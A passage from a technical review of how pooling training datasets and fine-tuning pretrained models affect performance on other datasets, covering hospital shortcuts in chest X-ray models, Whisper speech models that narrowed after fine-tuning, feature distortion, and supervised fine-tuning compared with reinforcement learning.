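Both special designs did better than ordinary pooling on the discharge notes but worse on the other two sets, by eight or nine points on the psychiatric notes. Lee and colleagues point out that the second design had earlier succeeded with 25 or more domains, and two may be too few for a model to learn what domains have in common. With only a few datasets and an unknown target, ordinary pooling is the better starting point.

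Model size and regularisation (measures against ordinary overfitting) need retuning for a pool of datasets, because the pool is larger and more varied than its parts. Vampire's network, with about 250,000 parameters, was large enough for four datasets. In the Gemma study, the probes were too flexible, since each took 2,560 numbers from the language model as input and had only a few thousand training examples. When Jafar and colleagues gave the pooled probes a random 250 of those numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.627 to 0.678 on medical questions and from 0.763 to 0.788 on reading comprehension. Picking the 250 with statistical tests gave at best 0.689 and 0.807, so most of the medical gain came from having fewer inputs.

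The range of settings they tried for the full probes was also too narrow. Tuning selected the strongest regularisation on the list for every pooled probe, which suggests that an even stronger one might have worked better. They also tried a popular method for improving transfer, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting some datasets better than others. Training with the penalty scored 0.669 on medical questions, and the same procedure without it scored 0.691. A developer who tries such a method should tune the plain version just as carefully, or gains from tuning may be mistaken for gains from the method.

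Comparing a model trained on the full pool with one trained on the original dataset alone shows whether the added dataset is worth using. Repeating the comparison with the pool cut to the size of the original dataset shows whether the gain comes from variety or only from quantity.

The measured benefit of pooling also depends on which single-dataset model it is compared with. In the medical notes, ordinary pooling averaged 79.9 over the three targets. Models trained on a single source averaged 77.0 when the better source was chosen for each target, and 69.7 across both sources. A developer with no labelled target data cannot know which source is better, so pooling's realistic advantage is between three and ten points.

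### When the dataset gives away the label

Pooling datasets can also create a shortcut that none of them contained. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and 90% of A's but only 10% of B's come from patients with pneumonia. A model that recognises only the hospital, and answers "pneumonia" for every image from A and "healthy" for every image from B, is right on 90% of the pooled test set. At a third hospital, where half the patients have pneumonia, it is right 50% of the time. The model could not have learned this rule from either hospital's data alone, because all the images would have come from the same hospital.

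A model that looks at the lungs may be less accurate than one that only identifies the hospital. Suppose the visible signs give the right diagnosis for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. At hospital A, 180 of the 900 ill patients and 80 of the 100 healthy ones then have clear-looking lungs. A patient there with clear-looking lungs is still ill 69% of the time, so the best guess is "pneumonia". At hospital B, the best guess is "healthy" even when the lungs look diseased. The most accurate rule on the pooled data therefore ignores the lungs and uses only the hospital.

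The AUROC within each hospital reveals the problem. It is 0.5, because the model gives every patient in a hospital the same answer. The accuracy for each combination of hospital and diagnosis also reveals it, since it is 100% for ill patients at A and healthy patients at B, and 0% for everyone else. The overall accuracy at each hospital does not, because it is 90% at both.

Real hospitals can differ almost as much. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. The difference came partly from the patients and partly from the labelling, since Mount Sinai's labels included reports that mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The study tested on a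 third source, in Indiana, where the rate was 1.0%. The scores are AUROC.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 within the two hospitals, about the same as the dedicated models. Its higher combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore orders a random pair of one pneumonia case and one other image correctly 73% of the time and ties 25% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this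 rule, which uses nothing in the image.

In this comparison, pooling mainly inflated the score and did not clearly harm the model. The pooled model scored 0.815 on Indiana, higher than either single-hospital model. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885, so the improvement is uncertain.

The researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, to isolate the effect of the hospitals' different pneumonia rates. Five per cent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied from set to set.

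| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The model seemed to do better on the hospitals in the pool as the difference in rates grew. The balanced set gave the highest score on Indiana. The intervals for Indiana extend about 0.09 on each side, so the differences between its five scores are not conclusive, but the large gains on the pooled test clearly did not carry over to Indiana.

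Removing the identifying marks from the images is unlikely to solve this. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify its source. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also distinguish inpatient images from emergency department images every time, because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a network trained on a single hospital's data could learn to predict pneumonia from where the image was taken.

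Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding training data from a second hospital makes a model worse. They used four public chest X-ray datasets and nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For each label, they trained one model on data from a single hospital and another on data from that hospital plus a second, then tested each model on both hospitals. They compared the models by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Adding the second hospital lowered it in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the second hospital was part of the test. When they cut the combined dataset to the size of the original one, the share rose to 51%, so the additional images had offset some of the harm.

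The errors match what we would expect if the model used the hospital as a shortcut for diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be predicted correctly from the hospital alone, such as ill patients from the hospital where the disease was more common, and fell for the others. The harm also tended to be greater when the disease was less common at the added hospital than at the original one.

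The worst-group accuracies were very low throughout, with a median of 0.16 for pneumonia, probably because the models missed most of the ill patients in at least one hospital. Some of the loss may simply come from adding data with few cases, which makes a model less likely to call any image positive. Lowering the cutoff for a positive answer might recover part of that loss, but it would not remove a shortcut.

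Compton and colleagues also tested balancing, discarding images, usually of healthy patients, from the hospital with less disease until the rates match. In the 47 cases where adding a hospital had hurt, balancing beat the unbalanced pool 45 times, but the balanced pool also beat the single hospital in only 33 of those 45. In the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, most likely because it discarded data. At equal total size, balancing cut the share of harmful additions from 51% to 16%. It is therefore a sensible default when label rates differ widely and data are plentiful. Giving more weight to the rarer combinations avoids discarding images, but Compton and colleagues did not test it.

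### Diluting a good source

A pool can also be worse than its best member without any shortcut. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) studied CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify an image by comparing it with class names. They trained it on each of six web collections and measured its effective robustness, or accuracy beyond the predicted level, on unusual test images. No collection was best on every test. Shutterstock's stock photographs gave the best results on sketches, and images from Reddit gave the greatest robustness on objects in unusual positions.

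Mixing the two datasets did not combine their strengths. A model trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION was between the models trained on 15 million images from either one in robustness, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. A model trained on all 30 million images stayed on the same line as the smaller mixture, so the extra data did not improve robustness. For each kind of test image, the model trained on the best single source was more robust than the model trained on the mixture.

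This is consistent with the success of the speech pool, because the speech scores include the benefit of a larger training set, which effective robustness is designed to exclude. A developer who cares about the final error rate may still gain from a pool with lower effective robustness than its best single dataset.

Nguyen and colleagues also found a way to predict the effect of pooling that takes little compute. When they averaged the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, the combination fell on almost the same line as a single model trained on an equal mixture. A developer who already has a model for each dataset can therefore estimate the robustness of a pool before training on it, though the evidence comes mainly from CLIP models.

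The YFCC and LAION collections each contain many kinds of image. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) separated the kinds in LAION. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (drawings, paintings and similar) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on most of these images. They used the classifiers to extract 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions from LAION, then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each, varying only the mix of photographs and renditions. The table gives accuracy in percent on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

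| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million renditions, the rest photographs | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million renditions, the rest photographs | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 16 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by 1.1 points. The last 3 million renditions added only 1.3 points, so most of the benefit came from including renditions at all. Models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate on renditions as models trained on random LAION samples of the same size, and increasing the training set from 4 million to 57 million images did not close this gap.

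Photographs still helped with renditions, since models that started with more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the best overall result came from a mixture in which neither kind outnumbered the other by more than three to one. They are inconsistent about which kind should be more numerous, so a developer should test mixtures with more photographs and mixtures with more renditions.

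### Datasets that teach wrong answers

In search engines, an added dataset can hurt in another way. A retrieval model learns from queries, each paired with a relevant passage and several "hard negatives", passages that resemble the query but supposedly do not answer it. Researchers usually test such models on BEIR, a collection of retrieval datasets from many fields, and score them by nDCG@10. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

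*Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with a widely used pool of 15 training datasets, containing 1.6 million query–passage pairs, and retrained the model with each dataset left out in turn. Leaving out ELI5, which contains questions from a Reddit forum, raised the average score on 14 BEIR datasets from 0.519 to 0.525. Dropping eight datasets left 680,000 pairs, less than half of the original data, and the average reached 0.529.

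The gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose which datasets to drop by looking at BEIR scores. Six of the seven datasets they kept also correspond to test sets in BEIR, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, and dropping the others gave these six a larger share of the training data. The experiment shows that some of the 1.6 million pairs did not help on BEIR, but it does not show that a model trained on the smaller pool would do better on unfamiliar material.

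Their second experiment is more relevant to unfamiliar data. Annotators of retrieval datasets usually mark only one or two relevant passages for each query, which leaves many good answers treated as negatives. A model trained on these false negatives learns to rank correct answers low. Thakur and colleagues used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and then GPT-4o, to check the negatives in the remaining datasets. They found at least one false negative for more than half of the queries in MS MARCO, the largest dataset, but for only about 3% of those in a dataset of scientific papers.

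Relabelling the wrong negatives as positives and retraining raised the average on seven BEIR datasets outside the training pool from 0.425 to 0.445. This was a larger gain than on all 16 datasets, where the average rose from 0.508 to 0.515. On a separate benchmark covering five specialised fields, such as law and finance, the average rose from 0.368 to 0.386. Deleting the wrong negatives helped less.

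Relabelling needs a capable model. *ARHN* (2026), which used openly available language models for relabelling, found that an 8-billion-parameter model changed 3.1 negatives per query to positives, while a 32-billion-parameter version changed 1.6. The smaller model was probably making more mistakes, such as accepting passages that were only partly relevant. Developers should therefore have people check a sample of the changed labels before training on them.

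### Deciding whether to add a dataset

A developer should add a dataset to the pool if it improves the score on datasets outside the pool and does not clearly lower the accuracy of any group of examples that matters. In practice this takes five steps:

1. Map the labels to a common set and have the same people re-label a sample of the new dataset and the old ones. If the rules differ and relabelling is too expensive, leave the dataset out, or mark its source if the model will work only on datasets in the pool.
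2. Compare how common each label is in the new dataset and in the pool. If the rates differ several-fold, balance them, and keep the unbalanced version for comparison.
3. Set aside at least two datasets that are not in the pool and do not share its origins. Jafar and colleagues found 29 near-duplicate questions across two of their medical datasets, which both drew on the same medical exams. They checked their results by leaving out both datasets together.
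4. Train with and without the new dataset, tuning each version equally. Compare the two on the outside datasets and, for every dataset in the pool, on each label separately.
5. Repeat the comparison with the enlarged pool cut to its old size.

If the model improves at both sizes, the new dataset adds useful variety and is worth adding to the pool. If it improves only at full size, the dataset is still worth adding, but more data from a cheaper source might help as much. If it improves only on test sets drawn from the pool, the model has probably learned to recognise the datasets, and the developer should leave the new one out or balance it first. If the difference on the outside datasets is smaller than its uncertainty, the smaller pool is better because training takes less time and there are fewer labels to check.

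The rule changes if the new dataset is itself the target. A developer who wants Vampire to solve Coq problems as well as Mizar problems needs to train on both, and the right baseline is a separate network for each. A loss of 5% on Coq may be acceptable if it avoids having to maintain four networks.

The decision also applies only to the current pool. A collection of drawings helps a model a lot if it has seen only photographs, but very little if it has already seen 16 million drawings, so a dataset that failed the test once may pass after the pool changes.

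## Fine-tuning a pretrained model on one dataset

Fine-tuning a broad base model such as Whisper on one dataset usually improves it on that source, but it can also narrow the range of conditions in which the model works well. The fine-tuned model may then do worse than the base model on a different dataset.

Source drop and target drop cannot show this loss, because neither uses the base model's score. The comparison that does is

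change from fine-tuning = error of the fine-tuned model on the target − error of the base model on the target.

A positive result means that the model performs worse on other datasets than it did before fine-tuning. The developer already has the base model, so the comparison takes one extra test run and no training.

### A leaderboard winner that lost to its own base model

In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) fine-tuned "turbo", a version of Whisper large v3 with a much smaller decoder, on 997 hours of Turkish speech, just over half of it from one collection of podcasts. The maintainer of a public Turkish leaderboard tested the model, and it came first on the two test sets that its training data covered. On speech from media channels, its word error rate was 9.02%, compared with 12.17% for unmodified turbo. But on a private set of noisy recordings, its error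 rate was 12.82%, higher than unmodified turbo's 11.87%.

Outsiders cannot inspect the private set, so Gündüz used a test built by another team at the same institution. The team took 100 clips from the Turkish part of FLEURS and made 20 versions of each: the clean original, three levels of background noise, four levels of the compression used in internet calls, and the 12 combinations of noise and compression. The table gives word error rates for unmodified turbo and five fine-tuned models. The last column gives the 95% interval for how much worse each one did than unmodified turbo over all 20 conditions.

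| Model | Clean | Noise only | All 20 conditions | Loss against the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified turbo | 6.55 | 9.12 | 10.92 | – |
| Most varied training mixture | 7.43 | 10.66 | 12.24 | 0.2 to 2.7 |
| Training with added noise and echo | 7.95 | 11.91 | 13.11 | 0.8 to 3.9 |
| Average of the noise-trained model and the leaderboard winner | 8.71 | 11.52 | 13.13 | 0.8 to 4.0 |
| Leaderboard winner | 9.18 | 12.03 | 13.49 | 1.1 to 4.2 |
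| Mostly synthetic news speech | 10.58 | 14.33 | 15.27 | 2.9 to 6.2 |

The base model beat every fine-tuned version in every group of conditions. Models trained on narrower data tended to lose more. The worst trained mainly on news read by a synthetic voice, and Gündüz also used clips of that voice to decide when to stop training. The best of the five fine-tuned models trained on the most varied mixture and lost about half as much as the leaderboard winner. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the models also differ in other settings and in their starting points. The noise-trained and synthetic-news models both started from the leaderboard winner, and the varied model started from the noise-trained one.

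The leaderboard winner lost 2.6 points both on the clean recordings and over all 20 conditions, so noise and compression hardly widened the gap. It had become worse at this kind of speech, Wikipedia sentences read aloud, even though its training data included 8.3 hours of FLEURS. The version trained with artificial noise did not match the base model in noise either, losing 1.4 points on clean recordings and 2.8 on noisy ones.

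Only a comparison with the base model shows that fine-tuning hurt performance on the clean FLEURS clips. The leaderboard winner's error rate on these clips was 9.18%, while the base model's was 6.55%. The winner's error rate on media speech was 9.02%, a source drop of 0.16 points, which on its own would have looked like excellent transfer. The validation data that Gündüz first used to choose between models also hid the loss, because it came from the training sources.

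### The same test in Kazakh, with two kinds of model

To see whether the loss was specific to Turkish, Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper large v3 on 12.5 hours of Kazakh read speech from Common Voice and FLEURS. The error rate fell from 33.2% to 31.9% on FLEURS and from 48.9% to 48.0% on Common Voice, though the drop on Common Voice could be due to chance. On KSC2, a separate Kazakh collection with six kinds of speech, the error rate rose from 57.4% to 58.6%.

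In a second experiment, Gündüz compared two architectures. Whisper's decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, so it works partly as a language model. MMS, a multilingual recogniser without such a decoder, labels each short slice of sound with a letter or a blank, and a simple rule merges the labels into text. Gündüz fine-tuned both models on the same 12.5 hours of crowdsourced recordings from KSC2 and tested them on the other five kinds of speech. Neither model had been trained on KSC2 before, and fine-tuning could change a similar share of their parameters (2.0% for Whisper and 1.6% for MMS). The table shows the change in word error rate after fine-tuning, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean more errors.

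| Test speech | Whisper, trained on Common Voice and FLEURS | Whisper, trained on crowdsourced KSC2 | MMS, trained on crowdsourced KSC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced | +1.08 | (training source) | (training source) |
| Parliament | −5.66 | −10.02 | −3.52 |
| TV news | +1.30 | +1.76 | −4.44 |
| Radio | +1.63 | +3.56 | −3.43 |
| Talk shows | +2.94 | +6.58 | −1.49 |
| Podcasts | +4.04 | +6.72 | −2.93 |
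| All test speech | +1.25 | +2.23 | −3.46 |

In both Whisper columns, accuracy improved on prepared parliamentary speeches and fell most on unscripted podcasts. Gündüz concludes that the damage grows with distance from the read speech in the training data. The first column supports this only loosely. After correction for testing six kinds of speech, only the losses on podcasts, TV news and crowdsourced recordings are clearly above zero, and the crowdsourced recordings are close to read speech. The base model also got 85% of the words wrong on the parliamentary speeches, so it had little accuracy there to lose. The second column gives stronger support, since all five changes remain significant after correction.

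MMS improved on every kind of speech, including podcasts. The two models changed in opposite directions in all three training runs of each, with averages of +2.28 and −3.60, and also did so when Gündüz counted errors in characters. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset therefore does not always reduce the range of speech a model handles well.

The experiment does not show which feature of the models matters. Gündüz suspects Whisper's decoder, which can adapt to the wording and style of the training transcripts. But the two systems also differ in pretraining data, training objective, output units, size, and how much room they had to improve. It would help to freeze either the decoder or the encoder (the part that processes the sound) within one model, and to test a third architecture that writes text step by step in a different way, but Gündüz did neither.

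### How fine-tuning can distort what a model learned before

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism for this kind of loss in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. In their networks, the lower layers turn an input into features, and a final layer, the head, turns the features into an answer. To adapt a network to a new task, developers usually attach a new head with random weights and then train all the layers together.

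A small invented example shows how fine-tuning can go wrong. The model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two properties of the input, b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained features, and v is the head. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. After pretraining, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so setting v = 2 gives the correct answer for every input. In the fine-tuning data, however, x₂ is always zero.

If the developer freezes the features and trains only the head, v becomes 2 and the model predicts correctly on all inputs. If the developer instead trains the head and features together, starting from v = 0, training on the fine-tuning data changes v and b₁ but not b₂. With small training steps, v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1. Training ends when v·b₁ = 2, at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The model then fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but predicts 1.25x₂ where the answer is 2x₂. Stopping earlier would not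 help, because v rises from 0 to 1.25 during training and is always well below 2.

The same thing happens with many features. If X holds the training inputs as rows, Y the correct answers, B the features and v the head, the gradient for the features is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

In a linear network, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the feature weights is zero along any direction at right angles to all the training inputs. Training therefore never adjusts the features in that direction, while the head adapts to features that have changed in the other directions. Kumar and colleagues proved for linear networks that, when the pretrained features are good enough and the target data vary in directions missing from the training data, full fine-tuning from a random head keeps a substantial target error throughout training. With frozen features, the target error shrinks to zero as the pretrained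 features approach the ideal ones.

They then tested the idea on real image networks with ten pairs of source and target datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy, in-domain | Average accuracy, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train only the head | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Train the head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training only the head did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten targets. Full fine-tuning did better on the other two, which were close re-creations of the source test sets. Using target data to choose the stopping point and learning rate barely helped full fine-tuning, which rose to 61.3, compared with 67.1 for training the head alone. The best method was to train the head first and then fine-tune the whole model, so that the head changed little while the features adjusted. In the invented example, that means starting fine-tuning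 at v = 2, where the error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the accuracy results. In one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-domain images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-domain images by 0.0167. In-domain features moved more, as predicted, but under the linear theory, features would stay fixed in directions that the training data doesn't cover.

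The theory also fits Whisper only in part. Gündüz cites it as the general explanation, but Whisper's decoder and output layer are already pretrained, so there is no random head to cause the distortion, and training the head first would not help. The theory still applies in that when the fine-tuning data contain no conversation, training does not correct the errors the model develops on conversation.

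### Remedies and how they fared

Four remedies are in common use, and Gündüz tried them all, some of them in combination. Weight interpolation mixes the fine-tuned model with the base model, one weight at a time:

θ(α) = αθ_FT + (1 − α)θ₀,

where θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, θ_FT for the fine-tuned ones, and α is between 0 and 1. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.70 after fine-tuning, α = 0.7 gives 0.64. The result is a single model that runs as fast as either. According to Gündüz, earlier work on image classifiers found that this recovered most of the lost robustness while keeping the gain on the source.

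Checkpoint averaging takes the plain mean of the weights of several saved versions of the model, either from one training run or from separate runs. The formula has no term that pulls the model back towards the base model, but averaging makes the result depend less on any single stopping point.

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) restricts the change itself. Each large weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training adds only a correction,

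W = W₀ + s·PQ,

where s is a fixed scale, P has r columns and Q has r rows. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 and r = 32, training sets 64,000 numbers instead of a million. This saves memory and limits the directions in which the model can move, though not how far it moves. All the Turkish fine-tunes in the first table came from low-rank training, including the one that lost 4.35 points, so the method does not prevent the loss. There was no full fine-tune for comparison, so it may still have reduced it.

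The fourth remedy is more varied data. In a final attempt, Gündüz built an 875-hour mixture with more spontaneous speech from YouTube, removed FLEURS from it, and fine-tuned the full-size Whisper large v3 instead of turbo. The table gives word error rates.

| Model | YouTube speech | Synthetic medical speech | Synthetic news | FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified large v3 | 20.28 | 4.68 | 6.32 | 8.26 |
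| Fine-tuned, best checkpoint | 17.06 | 3.88 | 4.81 | 8.34 |
| Fine-tuned, average of three checkpoints | 17.01 | 3.71 | 4.66 | 8.16 |
| Average of two separate runs | 19.47 | 4.06 | 5.89 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned without any synthetic speech | 16.98 | 4.26 | 6.07 | 8.33 |

The fine-tuned model clearly beat the base model on the first three test sets, which come from sources that also supplied training data. On FLEURS, the averaged model and the base model performed about the same, with an interval for the difference from −0.20 to +0.40 points. This is much better than the earlier models, which had lost whole points, but it is not an improvement over the base model. FLEURS is also not fully independent, because its validation split was used to decide when to stop training.

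Averaging checkpoints within the run gave the best FLEURS score and added no computation at test time. Averaging across two runs did worse on every test set, probably because the second run used a lower learning rate and had not trained for long enough. Gündüz notes that Ducorroy and Riad found the opposite for disordered speech, where averaging within a run cut the error rate from 15.0% to 13.9% and averaging across runs cut it to 13.2%. Removing the synthetic speech from the training mixture did not change the FLEURS score and worsened the scores on the two synthetic test sets, so the synthetic speech did not cause the domain overfitting.

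Interpolating the fine-tuned model towards its base did not help. Every step towards the base raised the error on YouTube speech, and the best setting, α = 0.7, scored 8.32% on FLEURS. But the model had lost almost nothing on FLEURS, so interpolation had little to recover. Gündüz never interpolated the Turkish models that had narrowed badly towards their base. The only average in the earlier table combined two fine-tuned models that had both lost range, and it scored between them on clean recordings. The study is therefore weak evidence against a method that has worked elsewhere.

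The recovery comes from a single training run that changed the base model, the data, the training settings and the method of choosing a model at once. It shows that fine-tuning on a broad mixture need not narrow the range of data a model handles well, but not which change was responsible. The run also stopped after a third of the data because of an eight-hour limit, though a repeat over all the data did not measurably change the comparison on FLEURS.

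### Cases with little loss, or a gain

Light fine-tuning can leave a model's performance on other datasets almost unchanged. In *Learn to Pool*, Josef (2026) fine-tuned a small search model separately on two BEIR datasets, SciFact and FiQA, and tested each version on five. The version trained on SciFact's 809 queries kept at least 99.2% of the base model's score on each of the other four datasets, and the version trained on FiQA, a set of finance questions, kept at least 96.3%. Their scores on their own datasets rose by only 1.0% and 0.4%, so training had not changed performance much in either direction. The test sets had about 50 queries each, so losses of this size are hard to tell from chance.

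In the same experiments, fine-tuning also caused a much larger loss when vectors were merged. The search model stores many vectors for each document, and users can merge similar ones to save space. The versions above were trained with merged vectors. When Josef fine-tuned on SciFact without merging during training, the ordinary SciFact score rose by 1.3%. But after merging down to a quarter of the vectors, the base model kept 80% of its original score and the fine-tuned model kept 13%. A developer who uses merged vectors therefore has to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model on merged vectors too.

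Fine-tuning can also improve a model on datasets it wasn't fine-tuned on, especially if the base model is weak. Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, fine-tuned language models with 1.0 to 1.7 billion parameters on 14 Italian medical subtasks and tested them on six other datasets. They compared each model with its original version, which had four worked examples in its prompt and a program constraining its output to the right format. The table gives average scores.

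| Model | Original, unseen datasets | Fine-tuned, unseen datasets | Original, training datasets | Fine-tuned, training datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.1 | 35.9 | 17.3 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.2 | 39.3 | 36.8 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 27.6 | 31.4 | 24.2 | 59.4 |

All three improved on the unseen datasets, but by 4 to 12 points, compared with 27 to 42 on the datasets they had trained on. The original models had little broad ability to lose. A 32-billion-parameter model with four examples and no fine-tuning scored 61.7 on the unseen datasets, far above any of the three. Training on several datasets probably helped as well, so the result is better evidence about pooled fine-tuning than about fine-tuning on a single source. The Gemma model had also received extra pretraining on Italian medical text.

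### Fine-tuning language models with answers or with rewards

Developers fine-tune language models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce written answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a reward, for example for a correct final result. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that only RL carries over to new conditions.

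The experiments used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that takes text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into the number 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the rule. Both methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, and used equal amounts of computation. The scores are percentages under the changed rule.

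| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Including the starting checkpoint strengthens this result because it shows that SFT removed an ability the model had. However, the tests are unusual because they change the rule, much like a change in labelling rules, while the material stays almost the same. The training rule never varied, so a model could do well in training by ignoring the rule in the prompt. RL also failed when Chu and colleagues started it from a checkpoint with too much SFT. The model could not recover and kept applying the training rule. RL with no SFT beforehand failed too, because the base model's answers were too disorganised to score.

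One explanation is that RL changes the model less than SFT does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods at similar performance on a new task and found that RL kept more of the model's earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models on the new task, which measures how differently they spread probability over possible answers. RL samples answers from the model itself, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behaviour. SFT trains the model on answers from another source, however much they differ from its own. Weight interpolation also keeps the model close to the base.

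Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, that much of SFT's disadvantage came from how researchers had trained the models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an openly available base model, on datasets of about 20,000 maths problems or puzzles, then tested it on maths, programming, science questions and following instructions. The scores are percentages.

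| Training data | Maths | Programming | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths with long, checked reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same problems with short human solutions of uneven quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Maths training with long reasoning raised the model's scores on all four tests, while training on the poorer solutions lowered all four, including maths. Even training on a simple number game raised its programming and science scores, which suggests that the model had learned habits such as checking its work and backtracking when an approach fails.

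The results also depended on training time and model size. After one pass over the data, the model had improved greatly at maths but little or not at all elsewhere, as earlier studies had reported. Over eight passes, many of the other scores fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Very aggressive training made them fall again. A 1.7-billion-parameter model given the same data and training gained little or nothing on any test and sometimes got worse.

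Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared RL with SFT on different amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. RL, which produced eight answers to each maths problem, raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem, the usual comparison, did worse than RL. SFT came close to RL when trained on as many correct answers as RL had produced, about 39,000, and matched it when trained on the same total number of answers, 138,000, most of them wrong. The best SFT model did better than RL.

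That model took 90% of its training answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one. The developer therefore had to run RL first, so the result is better evidence that SFT can pass on what RL has learned than that SFT can replace RL. The averages can also mislead. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the RL model scored 45.7, the base model 9.2 and one SFT model 1.1. Guessing gives about 10, so 1.1 probably means that the scoring program could not read the model's answers and that part of the gap comes from answer format.

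The evidence does not settle whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL) transfers better. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that plain SFT can match or beat RL if the data are suitable, but *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found RL consistently ahead in legal translation. Ren and colleagues trained both on the same problems for the same number of steps and found that SFT beat RL on all five of their reasoning tests, but the total computation differed. A developer choosing between them should train both on the same problems with a similar amount of computation, and test the base model too.

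Changing the SFT loss may also help. Ordinary SFT adds −log p to the loss for each token of the written answer, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply this term by p, treated as a constant, so it becomes −p·log p. Tokens with very low probability then have much less influence on training, which should keep the model closer to how it already answers. The researchers report better results than ordinary SFT in maths, programming and tasks with images. Ren and colleagues point out that the training data were of uneven quality, so part of the gain may come from ignoring bad solutions.

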